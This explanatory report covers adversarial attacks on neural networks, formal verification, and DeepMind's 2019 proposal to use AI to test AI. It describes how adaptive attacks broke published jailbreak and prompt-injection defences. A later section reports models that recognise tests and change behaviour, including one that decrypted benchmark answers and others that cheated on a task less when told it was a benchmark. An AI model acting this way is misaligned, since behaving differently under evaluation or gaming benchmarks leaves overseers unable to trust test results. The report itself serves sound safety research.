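# Using AI systems to test and verify other AI systems, and the case for public tools

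## What adversarial evaluation and verification are, and where the proposal came from

Adversarial evaluation and verification are two ways to find out how an AI system behaves at its worst. Adversarial evaluation means deliberately searching for inputs on which the system fails. Verification means proving mathematically that no such input exists within a stated set. Engineers have long used both methods outside AI. Programmers try to break their own code with awkward test cases, and chip designers routinely prove properties of circuits. Machine learning researchers took up both methods during the 2010s, after finding that neural networks make gross errors on inputs barely different from ones they handle well. In March 2019, a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, argued that such searches and proofs would become harder to design as AI systems grew, that AI could help with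 the work, and that engineers needed public tools for it.

The group illustrated the problem with a photograph of a sloth. An image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, labels the photograph "three-toed sloth" with more than 99% confidence. Adding carefully calculated noise makes the same classifier label it "race car", again with more than 99% confidence. The noise changes no pixel by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

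### Specifications and the worst case

Calling the second label a failure presupposes some statement of what the classifier should have done. A specification is a condition that must hold for every input *x* in a stated set *S*. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as an implication: if the input lies in one set, the output must lie in another. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, use a number instead. Their function *F* measures how badly the network's output *f(x)* breaks the rule, and the specification reads

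*F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in S.*

Any input in *S* for which *F* is above zero is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the specification. In the sloth case, *S* contains every image in which each pixel is within 0.0078 of its value in the photograph, and *F* can be the highest score the network gives to any wrong label minus its score for "sloth".

Specifications can cover more than noise. Qin and colleagues required that a network predicting the motion of a pendulum with friction never predict a next state with more energy than the current one. For a system that reads handwritten amounts and adds them up, they set a limit on the error in the total, since a misread digit matters only through its effect on the total.

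Ordinary testing estimates a model's average performance on a given kind of data. Developers hold back some of that data, run the trained model on it and report the share of correct answers. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) contrast this "expected risk" with worst-case risk, the highest loss (a measure of how wrong an output is) on any input that could occur. Nobody can compute the worst case over all possible inputs, so they use a compromise called adversarial risk, which is the highest loss in a small neighbourhood around each typical input, averaged over inputs.

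A model can perform well on average and still fail badly in the worst case. If it fails on one input in a million, a random test set of 10,000 inputs will contain no failures about 99% of the time. Missing such rare failures may be acceptable for a photo album, but not where a single mistake would be catastrophic or where someone is deliberately searching for an input that makes the model fail.

### Searching for a counterexample

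An attack is an algorithm that searches *S* for the input with the largest violation. The word has a hostile ring, but a developer testing her own model runs attacks too. The standard example is projected gradient descent. For a given input, a computer can work out the gradient of *F*: for each pixel, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the violation, and how steeply. The attack moves the input a small step in the direction that raises *F*. If the step has carried the input outside *S*, the attack replaces it with the nearest point of *S*. Then it repeats:

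*new x = Proj( x + η · gradient of F )*

Here *η* is the step size, and *Proj* moves the result back into the allowed set if it has left it. When *S* limits each pixel separately, the projection clips each pixel to its allowed range. For example, a pixel that starts at 0.500 and may move by at most 0.031 goes to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530 in steps of 0.010. The next step would take it to 0.540, so the projection sets it to 0.531.

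The method climbs to a local peak of *F*, which may not be the highest one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the climb from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) is a later refinement of the method.

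However, a search that finds no counterexamples does not prove that a network is robust. Uesato and colleagues re-examined several published defences, meaning modifications that supposedly make a network robust. One defence, which first filters noise out of the image, had kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers used. A stronger attack found counterexamples that the earlier one had missed, and accuracy fell to 0%.

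Goodfellow and Papernot made the general point in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) that an engineer whose tests find *n* failing inputs knows that at least *n* inputs fail, but for security she needs to know that at most *n* do.

### Proving that there is none

A verifier takes a network and a specification and returns one of three answers: the specification holds, it is violated, or unknown. The verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case one way or the other. (*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines completeness as proving every true property, which for a sound verifier comes to much the same.)

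*S* usually contains far too many inputs to try, so a proof has to cover them all at once. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) start from the same problem as an attack, finding the largest value of *F* over *S*, but they compute an upper bound on that value. The bound is valid no matter when the computation stops. If it is zero or less, no counterexample exists.

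A verifier may compute a ceiling on *F* instead of its exact maximum because finding the maximum is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Suppose the true maximum is −0.4, so the specification holds. A ceiling of −0.1 proves it. A ceiling of +0.2 is also correct but proves nothing, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the specification is true. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. Many of the fastest verifiers are of this kind and rely on bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer.

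### How the two methods bracket the truth

Running both an attack and a sound verifier gives upper and lower bounds on a network's worst-case accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every allowed change. This works because an attack errs only by missing failures and a sound verifier only by missing proofs. Suppose there are 1,000 test images, each with its own small neighbourhood of allowed changes. An attack breaks 420 of them, counting those the network gets wrong with no change, and a verifier proves 350 safe. Worst-case accuracy is then between 35% and 58%, and the other 230 images are undecided. Better methods can only narrow this range, with a better attack lowering the upper bound and a better verifier raising the lower one.

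In practice, brackets range from very tight to nearly useless. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They trained one on adversarial examples and the other with an added term that makes proofs easier. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the network fixed and changed the verifier, using 200 images from CIFAR-10 and a different measure of distance.

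| Network and verifier | Proved safe | Survived the attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, trained to ease proof | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 |
| Melis and colleagues, trained on adversarial examples only | about 0% | 41.99% | about 42 |
| Chiu and colleagues, older verifier (α-CROWN) | 2.5% | 72.5% | 70 |
| Chiu and colleagues, new verifier (SDP-CROWN) | 63.5% | 72.5% | 9 |

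The first pair makes it hard to choose between the networks. The one trained on adversarial examples looks more robust under attack, but its true figure could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 42%. The lower end is an extrapolation, because the verifier failed on each of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds and the experimenters stopped there. The other network's figure is known to within a point, but getting that certainty reduced accuracy on unmodified images from 73.55% to 53.69%. The second pair shows that the lower number can mislead when read alone, since the proved share of 2.5% was mostly due to the verifier's limits rather than a weakness in the network.

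All of this depends on the verifier being sound. An unsound verifier can push the lower end of the bracket above the true value, and verifiers are programs with bugs and rounding errors. One simple check is that the proved share must never exceed the share that survives attack. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports this comparison and finds that it does not. But the check catches a false proof only if the attack finds the counterexample that the proof rules out. For that reason, the benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) include SoundnessBench, whose designers planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent has trouble finding. The organisers can use these counterexamples to show that a verifier is wrong when it declares such a case safe.

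Even a perfect bracket covers only the set *S*. Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that nobody can list in advance every natural input around which a classifier should be stable, and that the small neighbourhoods in use are somewhat arbitrary. Proving 350 test images safe doesn't establish how the classifier behaves near a new image.

### The proposal of 2019

Two earlier research programmes led up to the proposal. One came from formal methods, the field that proves hardware and software correct. Such a proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (first version July 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) argued that AI makes all three hard to supply. They asked, for example, what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They advised specifying the whole vehicle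 instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. The other programme came from machine learning, where Goodfellow and Papernot wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test."

The DeepMind post *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 28 March 2019) defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, and divides the group's work into testing, training and proof. The testing work had moved from images to agents that act in simulated environments. Agents that matched human performance on average at finding a goal in a 3D maze failed on some surprisingly simple mazes, which random sampling almost never produced. The group's searches, one of them guided by a learned predictor of failure, found in minutes failures that random testing would have taken days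 to find or would have missed. The training work built a bound on the worst violation of the specification into the training objective, so that the finished network would be easier to prove safe. The proof work used the ceiling method described above.

In an interview that June, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli explained the common idea, that training examples are a partial specification. They fix the right answer for some inputs and leave the rest open. His team wanted a mathematical argument about those other inputs, not only a statistical one.

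The post ends with four research directions. Two concern specifications: extending them beyond small changes to images, and learning from human feedback what correct behaviour is. This report covers the other two.

The first argument, made in only two sentences, is that people will find it increasingly difficult to design attacks and verifiers well suited to AI systems as those systems become larger and more complex. If AI can help with the design, "this process can be bootstrapped to scale", meaning that existing AI systems can be used to build the tests and proofs needed for the next, more capable ones. The argument requires this help to improve at least as fast as the difficulty grows, but Kohli and colleagues offer no measurements of either rate.

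It also needs a way to tolerate the helper's mistakes, and the group had already published one for verification. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to supply the numbers, called dual variables, from which their method computes its ceiling on *F*. Any values give a valid ceiling, so a badly trained helper produces a loose ceiling and an "unknown", never a false proof. In search, an engineer can similarly check any candidate counterexample by running the model on it and computing *F*. That check is only as good as *F*. A pendulum's energy has a formula, but someone or something has to judge whether an answer meets a requirement such as "the answer must not be harmful".

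The second direction is publicly available tools that show engineers how a system might fail "before it leads to widespread negative impact", which Kohli and colleagues say would require some standardisation of the algorithms. Goodfellow and Papernot had already built such a library, CleverHans, with reference versions of known attacks and defences. When a researcher's new defence withstands her own attack, the defence may be strong, or she may have programmed the attack badly. A shared implementation makes the second explanation much less likely. They also wrote that high accuracy against a CleverHans attack "conclusively shows that the defense is strong", which is more than their own distinction between "at least *n*" and "at most *n*" allows. A well-programmed attack can still be the wrong attack for a given defence, as the noise filter that fell from 75% to 0% showed a year later. The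 two directions are therefore in some tension, since the first requires algorithms fitted to each model and the second requires algorithms that are the same for everyone. Kohli and colleagues call for both in the post without discussing how to combine them.

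## Why searching for failures gets harder as models grow

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a robust model and a poor search produce the same score. Uesato and colleagues call the part of the risk that an attack misses the model's "obscurity" to that attack:

*obscurity = true adversarial risk − adversarial risk measured with that attack*

Nobody can compute the true risk of a large network, so its obscurity can't be computed either. But the error always makes the model look safer than it is, because an attack can only miss failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether the attack would have found counterexamples if there were any. For most of the defences that researchers re-examined between 2018 and 2020, the original attacks would not have found them.

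### Gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness even against an attacker with full access to the network. Under new attacks, six of the nine kept between 0% and 9% accuracy and a seventh kept 55%. All seven had relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attack but does not remove the counterexamples.

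For example, suppose the violation *F* rises smoothly from −0.4 at a photograph to +0.3 at the edge of the allowed set. Projected gradient descent follows the slope upwards and finds a counterexample. Now suppose the designer rounds the network's output scores to one decimal place. *F* becomes a step function, flat almost everywhere, with jumps of 0.1. The gradient is zero on the flat stretches, so the attack never changes the image and ends without a counterexample, even though *F* is still +0.3 at the edge. An engineer can get around this by computing *F* at two points far enough apart to straddle a jump and moving towards the higher one.

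Rounding is only one way to spoil a gradient. Uesato and colleagues, working independently of Athalye's group, broke defences that spoiled it in different ways:

| Defence | What spoils the gradient | How the stronger attack copes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the image | Compression includes rounding | Compares *F* at points some distance apart | 15% | 0% |
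| Random resizing and padding | The network sees a different version each time | Averages the gradient over many random versions | 36% | about 1% |
| PixelDefend, which shifts an image towards typical training images | The gradient fades away over a long chain of computations | Compares *F* at points some distance apart | 75% | about 10% |

Adversarial training, in which developers train the network on counterexamples as they find them, held up. The network kept 47% accuracy when attacked with projected gradient descent. An attack that used no gradients was slightly less effective, and it found counterexamples that the gradient attack had missed on only 0.2% of images. A defence can therefore give real but partial protection, which a stronger attack does not always break.

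Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking. One is that random guessing finds counterexamples where a gradient attack finds none. Another is that an attack fails even when it may change the image without limit, which should let it turn a cat into a dog. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs do not cover every case of masking and are not conclusive.

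### Why each defence needed its own attack

Researchers responded to these failures by testing defences more carefully. The share of new defences that their designers tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But this extra testing did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had passed such a test, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

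One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask gradients. In each layer, the network keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so *F* stays nearly flat over a minute region and then jumps. A standard attack found counterexamples by luck. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image at each step, which revealed the overall slope. Their attack cut the accuracy of a network that combined the method with adversarial training from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone keeps accuracy far higher than that, so adding the defence had made the network weaker.

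Another of the thirteen defences is a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the network's scores shift abnormally. Its designers had already tried attacking it by averaging over the noise, but this had little success because the attack was maximising the wrong thing. Common attacks either push the wrong label's score as high as possible or stop as soon as the label flips, and both approaches leave traces that the detector picks up. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose scores matched those of an ordinary photograph of something else. The detector, which supposedly caught 71.4% of attacks, caught at most 17% of these. When the new attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

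None of this required new techniques, and the successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The attackers had to read each paper and its code, guess where the weakness was, and choose a quantity to maximise that fitted the guess. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack can't do that. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If they were right, the supply of skilled people limits how many models anyone can test properly, and the 2019 proposal fails for attacks. A later section covers AI agents that write attacks, which test that conclusion.

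### What changes with language models

The networks in these studies were small by present standards, so the results show that good attacks are hard to design, but not that designing them gets harder as models grow. The move to language models provides better evidence of that. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that it made the problems of adversarial machine learning harder to define, solve and evaluate. They attribute this more to the new models' generality than to their size.

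Text is the most obvious obstacle. A pixel can change slightly, from 0.500 to 0.510, but a word can't be changed by a small amount into another word. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token as a list of numbers. An attack can compute a gradient for those numbers, but following it usually leads to numbers that match no token. The attack then has to use a nearby token instead, which may have quite a different effect from the one the gradient predicted. In practice the attack tries large numbers of substitutions, a process that Rando and colleagues call close to random search. The search space is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

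Specifying what counts as a failure also gets harder. Nobody has a formula for harm, so researchers leave the decision to another language model, the judge, which makes errors of its own. For an image classifier, the allowed set *S* contains only images close to the original photograph, because if the alterations turned it into a picture of a dog, the label "dog" would be correct. For a language model, *S* grows to include almost every possible text, because harmful instructions are harmful whatever the request looked like. The search still has to exclude prompts that contain a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, since these reveal no new weakness.

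Finally, companies update their models without announcing it and add filters that outsiders can't inspect. A researcher who repeats an attack a month later and sees it fail can't tell whether the model became more robust or the company blocked only that attack.

Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers stopped simplifying them. They could limit an attack on a language model to a prefix of fixed length, much as they had limited changes to pixels. This seems at least partly right, and Rando and colleagues recommend such restricted problems for scientific work. Another reply is that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but think the models have improved mostly in average behaviour and little in the worst case.

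### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested twelve published defences for language models by attacking them (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Some defences address jailbreaks, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards. Others address prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email.

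The designers had mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose search algorithms with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attack. The first followed gradients. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose attacks. The third kept a pool of promising attempts and had a language model modify them. The fourth was a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. All four methods propose an input, score the result, keep the best attempts and try again.

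| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to or repeats the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Filters text with a separate model | PIGuard | 71% |
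| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the method |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

In earlier tests, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks that come with a standard benchmark. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark, where the adaptive attack reached 96%.

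An engineer can learn from these rates whether someone can break a defence, but little about how much effort or computing it takes. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and did not tightly limit computing. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the twelve. They did check the successful attacks by hand, which mattered because the reinforcement learning attacker sometimes earned a high score without breaking anything, for instance by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it.

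Gradients played almost no part in these results. Nasr and colleagues used them against only one defence and consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable. The method they used takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a string of just 20 tokens. Humans did better than automated search on text, although a short program had beaten any human attacker on images. On a selected group of text scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors 100%. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since it sets one algorithm against the combined efforts of hundreds of people, but they did find a counterexample in those scenarios whenever the automated search failed.

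### The arithmetic of rare failures

An engineer who doesn't trust her search can sample at random instead and use statistics. Suppose the system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, she looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

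Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

After 10,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. In a service with ten million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures daily. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, she needs about three million trials without a failure.

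A computer can run three million images through a classifier fairly quickly, but testing an agent takes much longer. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and one run can last hours. At one hour per run, three million runs take 342 years, or about four months with 1,000 copies running in parallel. When the developer changes the model, the testing has to start over. And when models take on work in which, as Kohli and colleagues put it, a single mistake may have large consequences, engineers have to rule out lower failure rates, which takes more trials.

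Even then, the bound holds only for inputs like those in the sample, so it doesn't protect against someone who picks inputs to cause a failure.

### Models that recognise a test

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the system behaves the same way in trials as in use. Language models may violate this assumption because, unlike image classifiers, they are increasingly able to distinguish trials from use.

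*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked twelve models to tell which of 746 records of conversations and agent runs came from tests and which from real use. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. The 2025 benchmark that *EvalDetectBench* built on had put the best model at 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent runs. Small differences between models mean little, because the answers depended partly on which company's model had written the conversation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American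 level within months.

Reading what a model writes is a poor way to tell whether it has recognized a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which compared two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time, but the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Developers can also examine a model's internal activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used these activations to tell test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for all six models.

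Recognising a test has sometimes clearly changed what a model does. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a case in which the model worked out which benchmark it was running on and decrypted the answers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, which added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor only from 57% to 53%. The effect on Fable 5.2 is large, though it was measured on a single task and peralice calls the result tentative.

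Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. This may explain why the single line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since it said that agent behaviour was being measured. The results also mean that an engineer can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model behaves better in tests.

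To correct a test result, a tester would need to know how much, and in which direction, awareness of being tested changes her model's behavior, and developers seldom publish either. In automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices had changed.

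One response is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers take recent conversations with users, remove identifying details and have the new model continue them before its release. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. But it is still a form of random sampling, so ruling out a one-in-a-million failure would take about three million replayed conversations. The conversations also come from people who were using an older model.

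## Why proofs do not keep pace with model size

A proof would avoid the problems of sampling and test awareness. It covers every input in *S*, however rare, and a verifier works from the network's weights, so there is no test for the model to detect. But verifiers are much harder to scale to large networks than attacks are. An attack runs the network on one input at a time, using a small multiple of the compute that ordinary use requires. A verifier has to account for everything the network can do across *S*, and with each layer its bounds tend to loosen or its list of cases tends to grow.

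### Bound propagation on a tiny network

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

*h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(−x),  y = h₁ + h₂*

Let *S* contain every *x* from −1 to 1, and let the specification be *y* ≤ 1.5. The specification is true because *y* is the absolute value of *x*, which is at most 1. Interval bounds, the simplest form of bound propagation, carry a lower and an upper limit through each step. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts *y* between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier returns "unknown".

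The ceiling of 2 is correct, but the network can't reach it. Both ReLUs would have to output 1, which requires *x* to be 1 and −1 at once. The interval calculation still gives 2 because it treats the two ReLUs as if they had separate inputs.

Splitting *S* at zero solves the problem. For *x* from 0 to 1, *h₂* is 0 and *h₁* is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. For *x* from −1 to 0, *h₁* is 0 and *h₂* is at most 1, so *y* is again at most 1. The two halves cover *S*, so the specification holds, but proving it this way requires doing the calculation twice.

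Stacking copies of this network shows how looseness builds up. Suppose a second copy takes 2*y* − 1 as its input, and a third copy takes its input from the second in the same way. No copy ever outputs more than 1, because 2*y* − 1 always lies between −1 and 1. But interval bounds give the second copy an input range of −1 to 3, and so a ceiling of 3 + 1 = 4. The third copy gets a range of −1 to 7 and a ceiling of 8. The ceiling doubles with every copy, reaching 1,024 after ten. Real networks are less regular, but each layer's calculation still starts from a range that includes values the previous layer can't produce, and adds some looseness of its own. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls the results "stupid mistakes", but adds that methods of this family work well in practice.

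### Relaxing and splitting

A ReLU is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative within *S*. A ReLU whose input is always positive passes it through unchanged, and one whose input is always negative outputs zero. Once every ReLU is decided, the network is a linear formula, whose maximum is easy to find. A verifier can reach this point by splitting each undecided ReLU into its two cases, but *n* undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion when *n* is 30. Some combinations may be impossible. Three copies of the tiny network have six ReLUs, which would give 64 combinations, but only eight can occur because the two ReLUs in each copy always receive opposite inputs.

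Linear relaxation reduces the need to split. Instead of two fixed numbers, it bounds each ReLU by straight lines. For an input *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. This gives

*h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2  and  h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2,  so  y ≤ 1.*

The *x* cancels, and the specification follows in one pass without a split. Any line *αz* with *α* between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and a verifier can adjust *α* to tighten the final bound. The lines still allow some impossible values. At *x* = 0, they let both ReLUs output 0.5, making *y* = 1, when the real output is 0. In a deeper network, the bounds for later layers would have to allow for that impossible value.

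Branch-and-bound combines relaxation with splitting. The verifier computes a ceiling on *F* for all of *S*. If the ceiling is above zero, the verifier splits *S* or one of the undecided ReLUs in two and computes a ceiling for each part. It discards every part whose ceiling is zero or less and splits the others again. The process ends when no parts remain, when the verifier finds a real counterexample, or when time runs out. The method is complete for ReLU networks because they have finitely many ReLUs to decide.

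Results from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* give an idea of how much splitting adds. Its ACAS Xu benchmark is a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved 54 of the 186 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds splitting through branch-and-bound, proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

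Developers keep finding ways to discard cases sooner. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a refinement of α,β-CROWN that can cut running time by more than half when proving that certain controllers are stable. In the worst case, however, each undecided ReLU doubles the work, so halving the running time lets a verifier handle only one more undecided ReLU in the same time.

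### What NP-completeness implies

Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced an early complete verifier in *Reluplex* (2017) and argued that its task is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether any input to a given ReLU network meets a set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Checking a proposed input is easy, but most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can always find the answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Such an algorithm would also give polynomial-time solutions to many famous problems for which none is known.

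One of those problems is to find truth values that satisfy a long list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 otherwise. A small network can represent the whole problem with one such unit for each condition and a few more to rule out values between 0 and 1. The problem has a solution exactly when some input makes every unit output 0. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any given network has such an input could therefore quickly solve every problem of this kind.

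The original proofs had gaps. One step guessed a real-valued input without limiting how many digits its numbers could have. The first version of the paper that repaired them, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), stated that there was "no reason to doubt the NP-completeness claim". *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) then showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

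The result limits what the 2019 proposal can achieve. Unless that common belief is wrong, no verifier, whether designed by a person or an AI system, can be sound, complete and fast on every network. A better designer can still find methods that work well on the networks people actually build.

But NP-completeness doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. It also doesn't explain why large networks are harder to verify than small ones, since it holds for very simple networks too. And it doesn't limit incomplete verifiers.

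Verification is often far easier in practice than in the worst case. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that Reluplex can often finish without splitting ReLUs. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations in theory. The first attempts at the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools, one of them written by an AI system, settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per property. Even networks built to encode logic puzzles can be manageable. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 of these, with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled every one.

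### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties. The competition also included two vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. They had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, about two thousand times fewer than VGGNet16. Their designers had cut the number of layers and attention heads because transformers are difficult to verify.

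| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

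These rates partly reflect how the designers chose the properties. For CIFAR-100, they removed properties that a basic relaxation could prove. For the vision transformers, they also removed those for which projected gradient descent found a counterexample. The VGGNet16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, so success on 18 of them doesn't mean the tools can verify every classifier of that size.

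Still, the table shows that parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty. A network with 67 million parameters and two inputs can be easy to verify, because a verifier can cut a two-dimensional *S* into pieces small enough that most ReLUs are decided within each one. With 3,072 inputs, halving each input's range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. The size of *S* also matters, because allowing only small changes to an image leaves more ReLUs decided than allowing large changes.

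Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, a program used to produce another of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more undecided ReLUs. Developers want to build networks that are easy to verify. In theory, every network has a near-equivalent with tight interval bounds, but according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, constructing it is likely to take exponential effort. Developers instead train networks to have tight bounds, as the DeepMind group did in 2019.

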